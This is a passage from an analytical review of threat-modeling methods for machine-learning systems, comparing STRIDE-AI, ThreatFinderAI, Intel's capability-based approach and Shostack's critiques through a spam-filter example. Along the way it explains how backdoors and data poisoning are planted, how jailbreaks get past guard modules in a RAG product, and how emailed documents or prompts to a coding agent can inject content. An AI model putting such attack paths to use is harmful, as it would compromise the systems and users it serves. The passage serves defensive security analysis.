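| Cost per event (francs) | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| Average cost per event | 40,000 | 252,000 | 246,000 |
| Most events × highest cost | 200,000 | 2,500,000 | 300,000 |
| Published expected loss | 139,647 | 1,822,151 | 292,027 |
| Published pessimistic loss | 233,629 | 2,667,088 | 582,141 |

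The published losses don't seem to follow from the ranges. At an average of 252,000 francs each, it would take more than seven events to reach the expected loss from lost customers, but the stated maximum is five. All three pessimistic losses are higher than the total for the maximum number of events, each at the top of its cost range. The ranges allow some outcomes beyond their limits, but those should be rare, and in the simulation at least one outcome in five exceeds those maximum totals.

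A Poisson distribution with an average of 2.6 events is a fair reading of "0 to 5" with 90% confidence, because it exceeds five about 5% of the time. It gives an average total of about 655,000 francs over ten years, and the median should be somewhat lower. The published median is nearly three times as high.

The legal dispute is the clearest case. If the company is 95% sure it will face at most one dispute in ten years, the most likely outcome is none. Even with an average of half a dispute per decade, the chance of none is about 61%, so the median loss should be zero. The published median is 292,027 francs.

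Von der Assen and colleagues don't explain how the software turns a range of events into a Poisson average, so the mismatch could come from an unusual formula, a programming error or a mistake in one of the tables. They also call the results "annualized", although the estimates cover ten years. If the losses are per year, the mismatch is ten times as large.

Losing customers is the biggest of the three risks on either set of figures, but a small firm might abandon the project at 1.8 million francs over a decade and go ahead at 650,000. The paper rightly says that nobody can prove the company's estimates correct, because there is so little data on AI losses. Users should still be able to rely on the arithmetic.

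### Adding a language model

The same group showed the tool again at a 2024 conference. In *ThreatFinderAI*, von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues applied it to an imaginary company's customer service chatbot. The demonstration had no test users, and the group announced plans to let language models help create the threat models.

Wäspi (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*, added an option to search a database for the threat descriptions closest in meaning to the assets in the drawing, instead of returning every threat linked to a group. A language model can then rewrite each description to fit the system and rank the threats by importance. The search does not depend on what the language model writes, and the tool still displays only threats from its library.

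The search produces much shorter lists. To test it, Wäspi asked four people (a security expert, an AI specialist, a software engineer and an economist) to each pick threats from a prepared list for two fictional systems, a health prediction service and a bank's anomaly detector. The four threats with the most votes for each system became the answer key. The prepared list contained threats that the tool should be able to recognize, so this test also could not detect threats missing from the library.

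With the default settings, the search found three of the four threats for the health service and none of the four for the bank. The best settings found all four in both cases, in a list of five threats for the health service and seven for the bank. Those lists are far shorter than 1,668 entries, but Wäspi chose the best settings after trying many on the same two systems, and the best search method was different for each. On a new system, the search might do no better than it did for the bank with the default settings.

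The thesis also reports a "true positive rate" that is easy to misread because it is actually precision, the share of displayed threats that appear in the answer key. In one bank test, the tool scored 100% by displaying one correct threat, although it missed the other three.

The answer key rested on limited agreement. For the health service, the four people's sixteen choices covered nine different threats. Only one threat, recovering or identifying training data through the model, got all four votes, and two of the four threats in the key got two votes each. People with different jobs evidently worry about different things, which is also a reason not to treat the 44 threats in the healthcare test as the complete truth.

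Language models can introduce errors of their own. Bakka (2025), in *Applicability and Validity of AI-Driven Threat Modelling Tools*, found that some AI-driven tools listed assets that the real system did not have, and concluded that such tools can assist an analyst but cannot yet work alone. ThreatFinderAI is less prone to this error because a person places the symbols, but it has no similar protection against assets that the person forgets to draw.

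## How can an analysis record how much control an attacker gains?

A STRIDE table can show that someone might tamper with a spam filter's training emails, but not how much control they would have. An administrator who can rewrite every label, an annotator who can change a few unnoticed, and a spammer who can only add his own messages all fall under "tampering". In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid distinguish such attackers by their capabilities, which are specific degrees of control or visibility over an asset. They define eight types of AI asset and nine capabilities, and describe each attack by the weakest capabilities it requires. A team can then compare those requirements with what attackers could do to its own system.

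The grades record useful information that STRIDE leaves out. It is much less clear that the full procedure works, because the main case study hardly uses the grades and the researchers show no output from their matching software.

### Eight assets and nine capabilities

The asset types are:

- Inputs, such as an email awaiting a verdict, or everything that goes into a chatbot's prompt
- Outputs
- Output details or explanations, such as confidence scores
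- Datasets
- Model parameters, which include the weights and the activations (the intermediate values a model computes while it runs)
- Hyper-parameters, which here include the model's architecture and the settings for selecting data
- Validation or monitoring criteria, such as the accuracy a new filter must reach before release
- Validation or monitoring results

Most of these types are broader than the assets in STRIDE-AI's tables. Labeled, augmented and validation data, for example, all count as datasets. But outputs and output details are separate types, which is useful because model extraction is easier when a filter returns its score as well as its verdict. Listing the criteria is also helpful, because an attacker who lowers the required accuracy from 98% to 80% can get a damaged filter released without changing the model or its data.

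Four capabilities concern reading, four concern writing and one concerns blocking access. The stronger ones imply weaker ones.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example with the spam filter | Weaker capabilities it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | Copy the training set | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | Read one customer's emails in the training set | Indirectly inspect |
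| Indirectly inspect | Learn about it from its effects or from a related asset | Estimate the weights from the filter's verdicts | None |
| Monitor | Watch activity around it | See when the filter is busy | None |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part of it in any way | Overwrite the weights | All the others except monitor |
| Make limited changes | Change part of it, or change it within constraints | Reverse a few labels without anyone noticing | Contribute, influence, partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
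| Influence | Affect it indirectly | Change the weights by altering the training emails | Indirectly inspect |
| Contribute | Add data without reading what is already there | Report his own message as "not spam" | Influence and indirectly inspect, for his own data only |
| Withhold | Prevent access to it | Take the filter's server offline | None |

Monitor ranks below all the others, so it presumably means watching an asset in use without learning what it contains.

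The implications err on the side of caution. For instance, the ability to make arbitrary changes implies the ability to inspect, although some systems let people overwrite a file they can't read. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues want the team to start with the worst case and rule out whatever doesn't apply. This will cause some false alarms, because someone who edits a public web page may influence a training set that includes it without learning anything about the rest of the set.

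"Make limited changes" can describe two different situations. One attacker may be able to change only 5% of the training emails but alter those in any way. Another may control the whole file but have to keep every change subtle because people will review the file. A team should record which limit applies, because tighter permissions would help against the first attacker and closer inspection would help against the second.

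The grades also don't measure how much data an attacker can contribute, so a spammer who can contribute one email a month gets the same grade as one who can contribute a million.

### How access to one asset gives access to another

An attacker who can make arbitrary changes to the training data gains influence over the model and, through it, over the model's verdicts. He can't choose the weights directly, because the training algorithm still sets them.

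Control over part of an asset also gives the attacker a weaker capability over the whole. Suppose a dataset *D* combines *D*₁, from a source the attacker controls, with *D*₂, from a trusted source. Annotators look at everything in *D*₁, so the attacker can make only limited changes to it, and he has no access to *D*₂. He can still contribute to *D* as a whole, which may be enough to poison a model trained on it.

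Read access can also be indirect. A company doesn't normally deploy the training set with the model, so an attacker who breaks into the server won't find the emails there. But models memorize some of their training data, so someone who studies the filter's behavior can indirectly inspect the emails.

Some parts of the pipeline give an attacker who compromises them only limited control. A program that validates a dataset only needs read access, so taking it over need not let an attacker alter the stored data. The attacker could still falsify the validation results and cause the team to discard good emails, influencing the next version of the dataset. Training also needs only read access to its source data, and a team that enforces this protects the stored emails from being altered even if someone compromises the training code.

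The order of operations can matter too. Suppose the filter returns each verdict before copying the email into a retraining store. An attacker who tampers with the copying step can't change that verdict, but he can read the email and may affect future models.

Capabilities usually weaken as they pass between assets, but attackers can also turn a weak capability into a stronger one. For example, an attacker who measures how long a model takes to answer is indirectly inspecting its architecture. If he can match the timings to known designs, he may work out the architecture and gain the ability to inspect it directly. Constant-time programming blocks this step by making the running time independent of the program's secrets.

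The nine capabilities don't cover how long a change lasts. A hardware fault may alter a weight in memory until the server reloads the model, while an altered weights file will affect every later session. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish between transient and permanent writes in their discussion, so a team could note which kind applies alongside the grade.

### Matching access to attacks

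The procedure has five steps:

1. For each stage of the lifecycle, the team lists its AI assets and the vulnerabilities that could affect them, then records the capability each vulnerability would give an attacker.
2. It adds assumptions about components that come from outside, such as a pre-trained model.
3. It describes known attacks by the minimum capabilities they require. These descriptions form a knowledge base that other teams can reuse.
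4. It compares the attacks with the capabilities from the first two steps.
5. It chooses mitigations.

The first step is meant for people who know security but not necessarily machine learning. A hardware engineer may not know what evasion is, but she can report that a fault would let someone alter weights in memory while the model runs. The knowledge base can then show which attacks this makes possible.

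For outside components, the worst case is that an attacker had full control before the component arrived. Assuming this would rule out nearly every pre-trained model, so the team can argue for a narrower assumption using provenance records, the supplier's reputation or the scrutiny the component has received. Suppose the spam filter builds on a language model from a large company. It may be reasonable to assume that no outsider could overwrite the weights on the company's servers. But if the company trained the model on public web pages, an attacker could have edited those pages, so the team should still record influence over the weights. Popularity is weaker evidence, since a backdoored model can work normally for everyone who never uses the trigger.

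Together, these findings and assumptions make up the "adversary footprint", a set of pairs (*a*, *c*), where *c* is a capability that someone could have over the asset *a*. An attack has requirements (*a*₁, *r*₁), …, (*a*ₙ, *r*ₙ). It is in scope if, for every *i*, the footprint contains a pair (*a*ᵢ, *c*) in which *c* equals or implies *r*ᵢ. The team gets a list of the vulnerabilities that satisfy each requirement if the attack is in scope, or the unmet requirement if it is not.

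This rule has no separate step that passes capabilities from one asset to another, so the team has to work out those effects while compiling the footprint. The pairs also don't identify the attacker. If only the annotation firm can add training data and only employees can submit inputs, the rule will match an attack that needs both, even though nobody could carry it out alone. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tell teams to distinguish between attackers, but their pseudocode doesn't show how the match uses that information.

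The opposite mistake, wrongly ruling an attack out of scope, is more dangerous. The published algorithm goes through the attacks once and doesn't add the result of a successful attack to the footprint. If timing measurements reveal the architecture, and another attack requires the attacker to inspect the architecture, the algorithm can label the second attack out of scope. The team could fix this by adding each attack's result to the footprint and repeating the match until nothing new appears.

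### What a backdoor needs

The most detailed example is a backdoor in an image classifier that screens online ads for content such as racism or political extremism. The attacker chooses a trigger, perhaps a pattern of noise too faint for people to see, and gets it into training images labeled "benign". The classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless ads. The attacker then adds the pattern to a banned ad, which the classifier lets through.

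To find the minimum requirement for the training data, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues compare four ways of planting the trigger.

| Method | Capability over the training data | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Alter images in a public dataset that the victim will use | Make limited changes | The changes have to escape notice |
| Alter images while the victim collects or stores them | Make limited changes | The changes have to escape notice |
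| Compromise the library that augments images during training | Make arbitrary changes | Teams rarely save or review augmented images, so the changes needn't be subtle |
| Submit harmless-looking images with the trigger to a collection or retraining pipeline | Contribute | The attacker can't read or change anyone else's images |

"Contribute" is the weakest of these levels of control, so it becomes the requirement. If the knowledge base required "make limited changes" instead, it wouldn't match an attacker who only submits his own images. For the inputs, the minimum is "make limited changes", because the attacker only adds the trigger to an ad. He needs both capabilities, so the attack fails if he plants the trigger but can't afford ad space.

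NIST (2025), the US standards agency, supports this breakdown with a separate list of six attacker capabilities. It describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and testing data, counting the inputs to a deployed model as testing data. But NIST notes that an attacker can also create a backdoor by controlling the source code, particularly if the victim outsources training, or by inserting a trigger directly into the model. The knowledge base would need separate entries for these methods, because the matching rule requires every condition in an entry to be met and doesn't allow alternatives.

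NIST's list also separates attackers who can choose the labels of their training examples from those who can't. Intel's "contribute" covers both, although planting a trigger is harder if someone else decides which images are labeled benign.

In the spam filter example, suppose users can mark a message as "not spam", and the team adds those messages to next month's training set. A spammer with an account can then contribute training data, which is the attack's first requirement. The attack also requires limited changes to inputs, and the spammer can make arbitrary changes because he writes his own emails. His capabilities match the requirements, so the backdoor is in scope. If the team stops training on user reports and the spammer has no other way to add data, he no longer meets the first requirement and the attack is out of scope.

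The match doesn't show whether the attack would succeed. Ten reports meet the requirement as well as ten thousand do, but ten may have no effect on a training set of two million emails. The team would have to test how many reports the attack needs.

A team can also leave the vulnerability in place and limit the damage. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest checking the model's output against a second model's output, or against a non-AI source such as a laser sensor in a self-driving car. For the spam filter, the team could add a second filter trained on different emails, which probably wouldn't have learned the same trigger.

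The rules for parts and wholes can cause an analysis to miss a backdoor. In one of their examples, an attacker fully controls the tool descriptions in a chatbot's prompt but can't see the user's question. They grade this as contributing to the complete prompt. Elsewhere, they treat arbitrary changes to some of the raw data as limited changes to the dataset. The attacker fully controls one part in both cases, but the grades differ. This matters because an attacker could activate a backdoored chatbot by putting a trigger phrase in a tool description. The backdoor entry accepts only limited changes to inputs, and contributing doesn't imply making limited changes, so the attack wouldn't match. The entry describes an image classifier, so a team with a chatbot should write a new entry.

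### The Enterprise RAG case

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply their method to Enterprise RAG, a product of their employer, Intel, that answers questions using a company's own documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. RCR Wireless' *Intel leveraging RAG to ease enterprise AI adoption* covers Intel's promotion of the product to businesses, and a listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, advertises it as optimized for Intel processors.

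The system takes in documents, emails, chats and technical databases, converts passages to vectors and stores them in a vector database. When someone asks a question, it retrieves and ranks passages, and the language model writes an answer. Guard modules check the content before the system builds the prompt and again after the model responds.

The analysis identifies seven main assets, including the documents, the vector database, user queries and generated responses. According to the analysis, the documents and the vector database are strongly protected, but a cleverly written prompt might get past the guards. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend focusing on that weakness instead of adding security measures everywhere.

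This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that the method found anything unusual. They don't report trying a prompt against the guards. They say that jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its restrictions, requires the attacker to write queries, bypass the guard and receive the unfiltered answer. The weakness they report, bypassing the guard, is already one of those requirements, so the analysis would reach the same conclusion about almost any guarded chatbot.

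The case study also makes little use of the nine capabilities. Its summary table mostly lists "read" and "write", which don't distinguish inspecting an asset from learning about it indirectly, or rewriting it from making small changes. "Contribute" appears once, and "execute", which isn't one of the nine, appears for jailbreaking. Nothing in the table corresponds to withholding, even though a system like this can go offline.

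Using the grades properly would have been more informative. If the system takes in ordinary incoming mail, an outsider can contribute to the company's documents by emailing an employee. The system then adds the message to the vector database. If a later search retrieves it, the outsider has contributed to the prompt and gained influence over the answer. Strict access controls on the database wouldn't stop this, because the system itself adds the entry. The table does mention fake data as a danger, but the conclusion that the database has strong protection doesn't account for how little access an outsider would need.

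Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say they have built an engine that automates the matching step. They include a diagram of how one would match a backdoor by hand, but they don't show the engine's results for Enterprise RAG or any other system. They also don't report how many attacks it can recognize, and they say the knowledge base is still under construction.

Their second example suggests that the knowledge base will be difficult to write. It concerns an imagined AI agent that writes programs in Rust and builds them with a tool called Cargo. In a dependency confusion attack, someone publishes a malicious package under the same name as a company's internal package, hoping that the build tool will download the wrong one. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list write access to the project's dependency file as a requirement, but in their account the attacker only writes a prompt, and the agent edits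 the file. Influence over the file is therefore enough, and an entry that requires write access could miss this attack.

### What happens to the six STRIDE threats

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide the traditional properties of confidentiality and integrity into grades and leave availability as it is, so their capabilities directly cover only three of the six STRIDE threats. They don't mention STRIDE themselves.

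| STRIDE threat | Closest match among the capabilities |
|---|---|
| Information disclosure | The four reading capabilities |
| Tampering | The four writing capabilities |
| Denial of service | Withhold |
| Spoofing | None, though it can be a way to gain a capability |
| Elevation of privilege | None, though it may give an attacker a stronger capability |
| Repudiation | None |

Evasion and extraction fit awkwardly into STRIDE-AI. They are easier to describe with capabilities, because the analyst doesn't have to decide which security property the attacker violates. A spammer who rewords his message fully controls an input and gains influence over an output. A customer who copies the filter can write inputs, read outputs and indirectly inspect the weights. A dishonest annotator's permission to edit labels complicates STRIDE-AI's definition of integrity but doesn't change his capability.

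The disadvantage is that a capability doesn't show whether anything is wrong, since every honest customer also writes inputs and reads outputs. Only the knowledge base shows which combinations of capabilities are dangerous, so a team can record every capability an attacker needs and still miss an attack that nobody has added to it.

Spoofing is the easiest of the missing threats to record. If someone can pose as the annotation firm and submit labels, the team can record the weak login as a vulnerability that lets an attacker contribute to the training data. Elevation of privilege is harder to record when it involves running code. Control of a server may give an attacker new capabilities over several assets at once, but none of the nine capabilities covers running commands, which is probably why "execute" appears in the case study.

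Repudiation is the biggest loss when an analysis uses only the capabilities. They cover an attacker who deletes log entries, because that changes monitoring results. But if the company denies that its filter blocked an invoice and no log ever existed, no attacker has read, changed or blocked anything. The analyst therefore has no reason to ask whether the filter keeps a log.

Denial of service corresponds to "withhold", which doesn't distinguish between a one-second delay and a day offline. If poisoning has reduced a filter to guessing, STRIDE-AI also treats the filter as unavailable, whereas in Intel's scheme the attacker has influenced the model. Since the capabilities describe attackers, they leave out mistakes made by a tired annotator, which STRIDE-AI's failure analysis would include.

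For AI agents, *ASTRIDE* (2025) keeps the six STRIDE threats and adds a category for attacks specific to AI. The extra category may remind an analyst to look for those attacks, but it doesn't record how much access they require.

A team can get most of the benefit by keeping the STRIDE table and writing the attacker's capabilities in its cells. For the spam filter's labeled data, the tampering cell might read "customers can contribute through the 'not spam' button; the annotation firm can make arbitrary changes to its batch". The repudiation column would stay, with a note on whether anyone logs the edits.

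## What does starting from assets add over starting from attacks?

Starting from assets helps a team find ordinary failures, such as a stolen password or a missing log, that lists of machine learning attacks often leave out. It is a poor substitute for those lists, though, because an analyst who has never heard of evasion or backdoors is unlikely to deduce them from an asset and a threat category.

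Mauri and Damiani contrast STRIDE-AI, which starts from assets, with methods built on a static catalog of attacks, and say it lets analysts easily check which security property a failure violates. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel say that a team can reuse an asset-based analysis when a new attack appears, that it works for models and datasets from outside suppliers, and that people who know little about AI security can contribute. Neither group compares the two approaches on the same system, so the claims rest mostly on argument.

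### One spam filter, two analyses

Suppose a small company buys a pre-trained language model, trains it further on tagged emails so that it recognizes spam, and sells the verdicts through an endpoint. An analyst picks five assets and asks about all six STRIDE threats for each, which makes 30 questions. The answers might look like this:

| Asset | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
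|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought-in model | An impostor supplies the file † | Someone alters the weights † | The supplier denies having sent this version | The licensed file leaks | The supplier withdraws the model | Loading the file runs hidden code |
| Tagged emails | An impostor sends a batch † | Someone adds emails or reverses labels † | An annotator denies an edit | Private emails leak † | Too many labels are wrong to learn from † | |
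| Test emails | An impostor sends a batch | Someone adds easy emails to hide errors | An employee denies removing a hard case | The annotators see the test in advance | The file is missing on release day | |
| Tuned weights | An old version passes for the new one | Someone replaces the file † | Nobody admits to releasing a bad version | Someone copies the weights † | Someone deletes the file | A developer without release rights puts a version live |
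| Endpoint | An attacker uses a customer's key | Someone changes a verdict on its way | The company denies blocking an invoice | Logs expose customers' emails | A flood of requests delays real mail | A customer reaches the administrator's controls |

A second analyst ignores the grid and works through five known attacks.

| Attack | How it could work here | Closest entry in the grid |
|---|---|---|
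| Poisoning | A dishonest annotator marks one advertiser's spam as "not spam" | Tampering with the tagged emails |
| Backdoor | The supplier's model already treats a certain phrase as a sign of harmless mail, and further training doesn't remove the habit | Tampering with the bought-in model |
| Evasion | A spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through | None |
| Model extraction | A customer sends thousands of emails and trains a substitute on the verdicts | Information disclosure from the tuned weights |
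| Membership inference | A customer compares the filter's confidence in a particular email with its confidence in similar ones | Information disclosure from the tagged emails |

The grid has 28 entries, and on a generous count, starting from the five attacks could also have led to eight of them. Daggers mark these eight. The other twenty include serious problems. A saved model can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, so the company could lose control of its server before the model classifies any email. Someone who pads the test set with easy emails could get a bad filter released. The company may also be unable to prove what its filter decided, and considering the five attacks would not lead anyone to check whether it can.

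On the other hand, the grid has no entry for evasion, which spammers will certainly try. Some of its other entries are too vague to show which defense is needed. An analyst who reads "Someone alters the weights" might compare the file with the supplier's checksum, but the check will pass if the backdoor was already in the supplier's copy. An analyst who reads "Someone copies the weights" might restrict access to the file, but a customer could still use the filter's verdicts to build a copy. The second analyst knows how these attacks work and would test the bought-in model for triggers and watch for customers who send unusual numbers of queries.

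The count of twenty extra entries to one overstates the grid's advantage. A longer attack list would include stolen keys and floods of requests, and several grid entries, such as the supplier denying which version it sent, may not be worth analyzing. The example shows that each list has entries the other lacks, but it can't show how often real analysts would miss evasion.

### What a new attack or a new asset costs

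In "top-down" analysis, which starts from attacks, a product team takes one attack, asks how someone could carry it out on the product, and then repeats the work for the next attack. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect this to become unmanageable as researchers publish more attacks. In their "bottom-up" method, the team examines the product once and compares each new attack with the result.

Suppose the company learns about sponge examples, inputs that slow a model down, after finishing both analyses of its spam filter. The second analyst adds them as a sixth attack and checks that attack against the five assets, which is quick because most of the assets are irrelevant to it.

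The first analyst doesn't need a new row or column, because the endpoint already has an entry for denial of service. But that entry describes a flood of requests, and the obvious control is a limit on how many emails each customer can send. That limit won't stop a customer whose ten emails each occupy the server for a minute. Someone has to realize that this entry needs reopening before the analyst can choose another control, such as a limit on the processing time for each email.

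Now suppose the company adds a "not spam" button and keeps customers' reports for future training. The first analyst asks six more questions and may notice that the reports contain private mail, or that someone could submit them from a stolen account. The second analyst rechecks the five original attacks and finds that any customer can now attempt poisoning or plant a backdoor.

For *a* assets and *k* attacks, the work comes to roughly this:

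| | Asset grid | Attack list |
|---|---|---|
| First analysis | 6*a* questions (30) | Up to *k* × *a* checks (25) |
| One new asset | 6 questions | Up to *k* checks (5) |
| One new attack | No new questions, but up to 6*a* old answers to revisit (30) | Up to *a* checks (5) |

A plain STRIDE grid has no advantage over starting from attacks when a new attack appears, and may be worse. Intel's claim depends on a record of how much access people have to each asset, which the grid lacks. If the first analyst had noted that customers can send the endpoint any text, anyone checking that record could quickly see that sponge examples are possible.

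The savings grow with the number of products. A firm with 20 products like this one would need up to 100 checks for each new attack. With Intel's method, someone describes the attack's requirements once, and software compares them with 20 existing records. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that researchers often publish a variant of an old attack as new because it needs less access. A firm with good records can assess such a variant by comparing the one lower requirement with those records.

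But somebody has to compile those 20 records and keep them up to date, and the records can lack the detail a new attack depends on. An analysis that recorded only reading and writing would have had no place for "contribute", the ability to add data without seeing the rest, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider unusually dangerous for AI. The argument for reuse is sound, and probably right for a large firm, but their paper doesn't show anyone adding a new attack to a finished analysis, and nobody at Intel has demonstrated reuse in print.

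### Models and data from outside

A team that follows an attack step by step has to consider every place where a step could happen, including the supplier's servers, which it usually can't inspect. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that starting from assets avoids this problem because the team can write down its assumptions at the point where the model arrives. Those assumptions concern how the supplier made the model, so two products that use it can share them, although a flaw may have different consequences in each. A supplier could use the same terms to state what it guarantees, without opening its systems to customers.

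This is a useful way to record the risk, but an analyst can find the same risk from a list of attacks without assessing the supplier. In *ADMIn* (2024), Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss apply such a list to the Aotearoa Species Classifier, an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from a photo. Its training images come from iNaturalist, which people generally trust. They still flag poisoning, because an attacker could break into the data repositories. That conclusion doesn't require knowing how iNaturalist protects the repositories.

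Kumar and colleagues also object that an asset-centric approach suits developers and vendors but may not be best for organizations that only use AI software. They make the point in one sentence, without evidence, but it is plausible. STRIDE-AI requires a failure analysis of each asset used in development, and an office that subscribes to a spam filter has never seen the training emails or the hyper-parameters.

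The method they propose begins with a diagram of how developers make AI software, from gathering requirements to monitoring the finished product. The analyst then follows five steps:

1. Take the standard diagram, which has ten processes.
2. Remove whatever the project didn't use.
3. Add anything the diagram lacks.
4. Go through the processes in order and note which attacks apply to each.
5. If more information would help, relate the attacks to STRIDE.

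The attacks come from research papers and fall into three groups. Attacks on data include theft and poisoning. Attacks on the model include altering it, copying it and working out the rules it applies. Attacks on inputs include evasion, denial of service, interception and prompt injection, in which someone words a request to get around the model's restrictions.

This probably doesn't serve consumers any better. The subscriber who doesn't know a filter's hyper-parameters also doesn't know which of the ten processes to remove, and Kumar and colleagues carried out both of their case studies with the software's developers. A subscriber could do a small asset analysis without the vendor's help by listing only the assets it can see, which are its own emails, its account and the verdicts. These three assets give eighteen STRIDE questions. The objection therefore applies to STRIDE-AI's long inventory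 of development assets, but not to starting from assets in general.

A few questions about assets would have helped in the second case study, on software that finds potholes and other road problems in images. Its private training data was in the cloud, and the analysis identified theft and poisoning as threats. Kumar and colleagues dismissed denial of service because only known clients could use the software. Asking how someone might spoof a client would have raised the possibility that an attacker could use a stolen password to pose as a known client.

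They also ruled out model extraction in both cases because the software was open source. This makes sense for the species app, whose data and algorithm were already public, but it needs more explanation for the road software, because publishing code doesn't necessarily reveal weights trained on private data.

### Which property does a failure violate?

Mauri and Damiani's claim about properties is the best supported, because they published the tables and used them on a real system. An analyst can look up labeled data in the tables and find "integrity" listed. But the claim that this is easy to check implies that different analysts would agree, and they don't for some of the most common attacks.

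Kumar and colleagues call evasion "a classic spoofing threat" because the attacker disguises an input to avoid detection. Microsoft's 2019 guidance likened targeted misclassification to elevation of privilege. Mauri and Damiani don't assign evasion to any one category. The choice of category affects a team's response, since teams usually respond to spoofing by checking identities, which is useless against a spammer who writes from his own account.

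Kumar and colleagues classify poisoning as both tampering, because the attacker changes data, and spoofing, because the attacker may do so to get something past the model later. Both classifications are reasonable, but an attack list doesn't require choosing between them. Kumar and colleagues skipped the STRIDE step in their two case studies because they didn't need the extra information.

STRIDE's security properties are more useful when there is no named attack to look up. An analyst who has never read a paper on adversarial machine learning can still ask what would violate non-repudiation at the endpoint, and may discover that the company keeps no log.

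### Who supplies the attack knowledge?

Non-experts can plausibly contribute to part of the work. The hardware engineer in Intel's example could report a fault that exposes a model's weights, then use the knowledge base to find the AI attacks that the fault permits. An accountant could tell the spam filter company which emails it must never leak. But the engineer is hypothetical, and the knowledge base can help her only after someone with AI expertise has described the attacks in it. In ThreatFinderAI's test, a pharmacy graduate ended up with every threat on the experts' list, but the tool's library supplied the threats.

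STRIDE-AI also depends on knowledge of attacks. Its tables have a "Known Attacks" column, which lists a direct attack for each of the eighteen assets except requirements. The column is meant to illustrate the threats, but for some assets the threats are hard to understand without it. For example, "tampering" with pre-processed data is vague until one reads about the image-scaling attack listed beside it.

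Attack catalogs describe how an attack unfolds. MITRE ATLAS arranges techniques by their role in an attack, from the first research on a target to the final damage, and includes real incidents and demonstrations by security teams. A company worried about extraction can use this to look for the point where an attacker would be easiest to stop, which makes it more useful than a STRIDE cell marked "information disclosure".

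A catalog covers only attacks that someone has already thought of. Mauri and Damiani are right that a fixed list goes out of date, but STRIDE-AI does too, in much the same way, since it relies on teams to keep updating their failure modes from the latest research. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend using both approaches together, and suggest that catalogs such as ATLAS could add the access each attack requires.

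### Shostack's objections

Adam Shostack would usually start by modeling the software rather than by listing assets or attackers. In *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?* (2014), he argues that there is "no direct line from assets to threats". At best, a list of assets helps a team know what to look for in the model, so the team needs the model anyway.

His example is a retail bank, whose main asset is money. Money moves between accounts only in the general ledger, but the website that shows customers their balances, the card systems and the programs that calculate taxes all have access to the ledger. A team that starts from the ledger and lists everything that can reach the money ends up describing nearly all of the bank's software. It also spends more than it needs to, because it has to bring in people who can explain the business.

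Much the same happens with training data. To learn who could alter the tagged emails, the spam filter company has to trace them from the annotation firm through cleaning and storage to the training program, which amounts to drawing a data-flow diagram. In the solar power case, the flaw in the labels was discovered because an expert knew where in the flow the operator added the labels.

Shostack was answering a reviewer of his book, Gunnar Peterson, who thinks starting from assets works better in banks, supply chains and healthcare companies. Peterson says this lets more of the organization join in and makes it easier to connect threats to business losses. Shostack agrees about the losses but finds that assets usually enter the discussion after someone has found a problem in the software. He concludes that people who know the software should start from it, while consultants who advise senior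 managers may do better with assets.

Kumar and colleagues think assets suit developers, whereas Shostack thinks assets become less helpful the closer someone is to the code. Kumar and colleagues seem to mean by-products of development that outsiders never see, such as a validation set, while Shostack seems to mean valuables that anyone can name, such as money. He has since returned to the question of who is doing the analysis in *Who Are "We"?* (2025), which compares techniques for a system's creators with techniques for outsiders, such as consumers comparing products.

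Part of Shostack's complaint is about the word "asset" itself. *Assets, Again*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, distinguishes between things you want to protect, things attackers want, and stepping stones to either. A team that lists only what it values can miss what an attacker is after. *The Asset Trap*, another post on the blog, discusses the Russian hack of the US government through SolarWinds software. News reports raised concerns about nuclear secrets and vaccine data. Shostack guessed that the attackers most wanted DKIM keys, which mail servers use to sign emails, because the keys would let them forge messages from officials that pass every validity check. He admits that he doesn't know whether he is right, but he is surely right that few organizations had listed those keys as assets.

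Intel's definition of an asset partly addresses this because it includes stepping stones. For instance, an attacker who wants to steal encrypted personal data has to read both the data and the key, so both are assets. But the team still has to think of the stepping stones. The five assets in the spam filter example leave out the password to the company's cloud account, which could give an attacker access to most of the five.

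Shostack also warns against starting with a list of attackers. He collected every serious list he could find for his book, and in *Who Are We Kidding with Attacker-Centered Threat Modeling?* he notes that they all left out children, who are very good at getting around Apple's limits on screen time. A list of attacks can have similar gaps.

His comments on Microsoft's 2019 machine learning guidance, also on the Shostack + Friends Blog, show how past incidents can shape a list. Three of the eight questions about harm to customers concern trolling or bad publicity, which he connected to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse. He found very little about bias. He also thought the catalog mixed problems that belong to different people, since those who worry about attackers reconstructing training data from a model are probably not the ones who manage software dependencies.

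He liked that the guidance combined very specific attacks with a general question about what harm the product could do. But it relied heavily on review questions, which he feared would encourage teams to leave threat modeling until just before release. He suggested asking earlier, and in the future tense, "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how will you know?" He also added a question about what the team will do each time it takes on a new data source.

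He left open whether attacks on machine learning should become subtypes of the STRIDE threats or have a model of their own. His general advice to start with the software works for the parts of the spam filter that the company built, since its developers can draw those from memory. They can't draw how the supplier trained the bought-in model, so for that part it is better to start with a short list of assets and the company's assumptions about each.

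## How well have these methods been tested?

Researchers have tested ordinary STRIDE in controlled studies, mostly with students, who missed roughly 40% to 70% of the threats on the researchers' lists. There is much less evidence on STRIDE for machine learning. Its case studies mainly show that analysts can fill in the categories, not that they found most of the threats.

### Precision, recall, time and agreement

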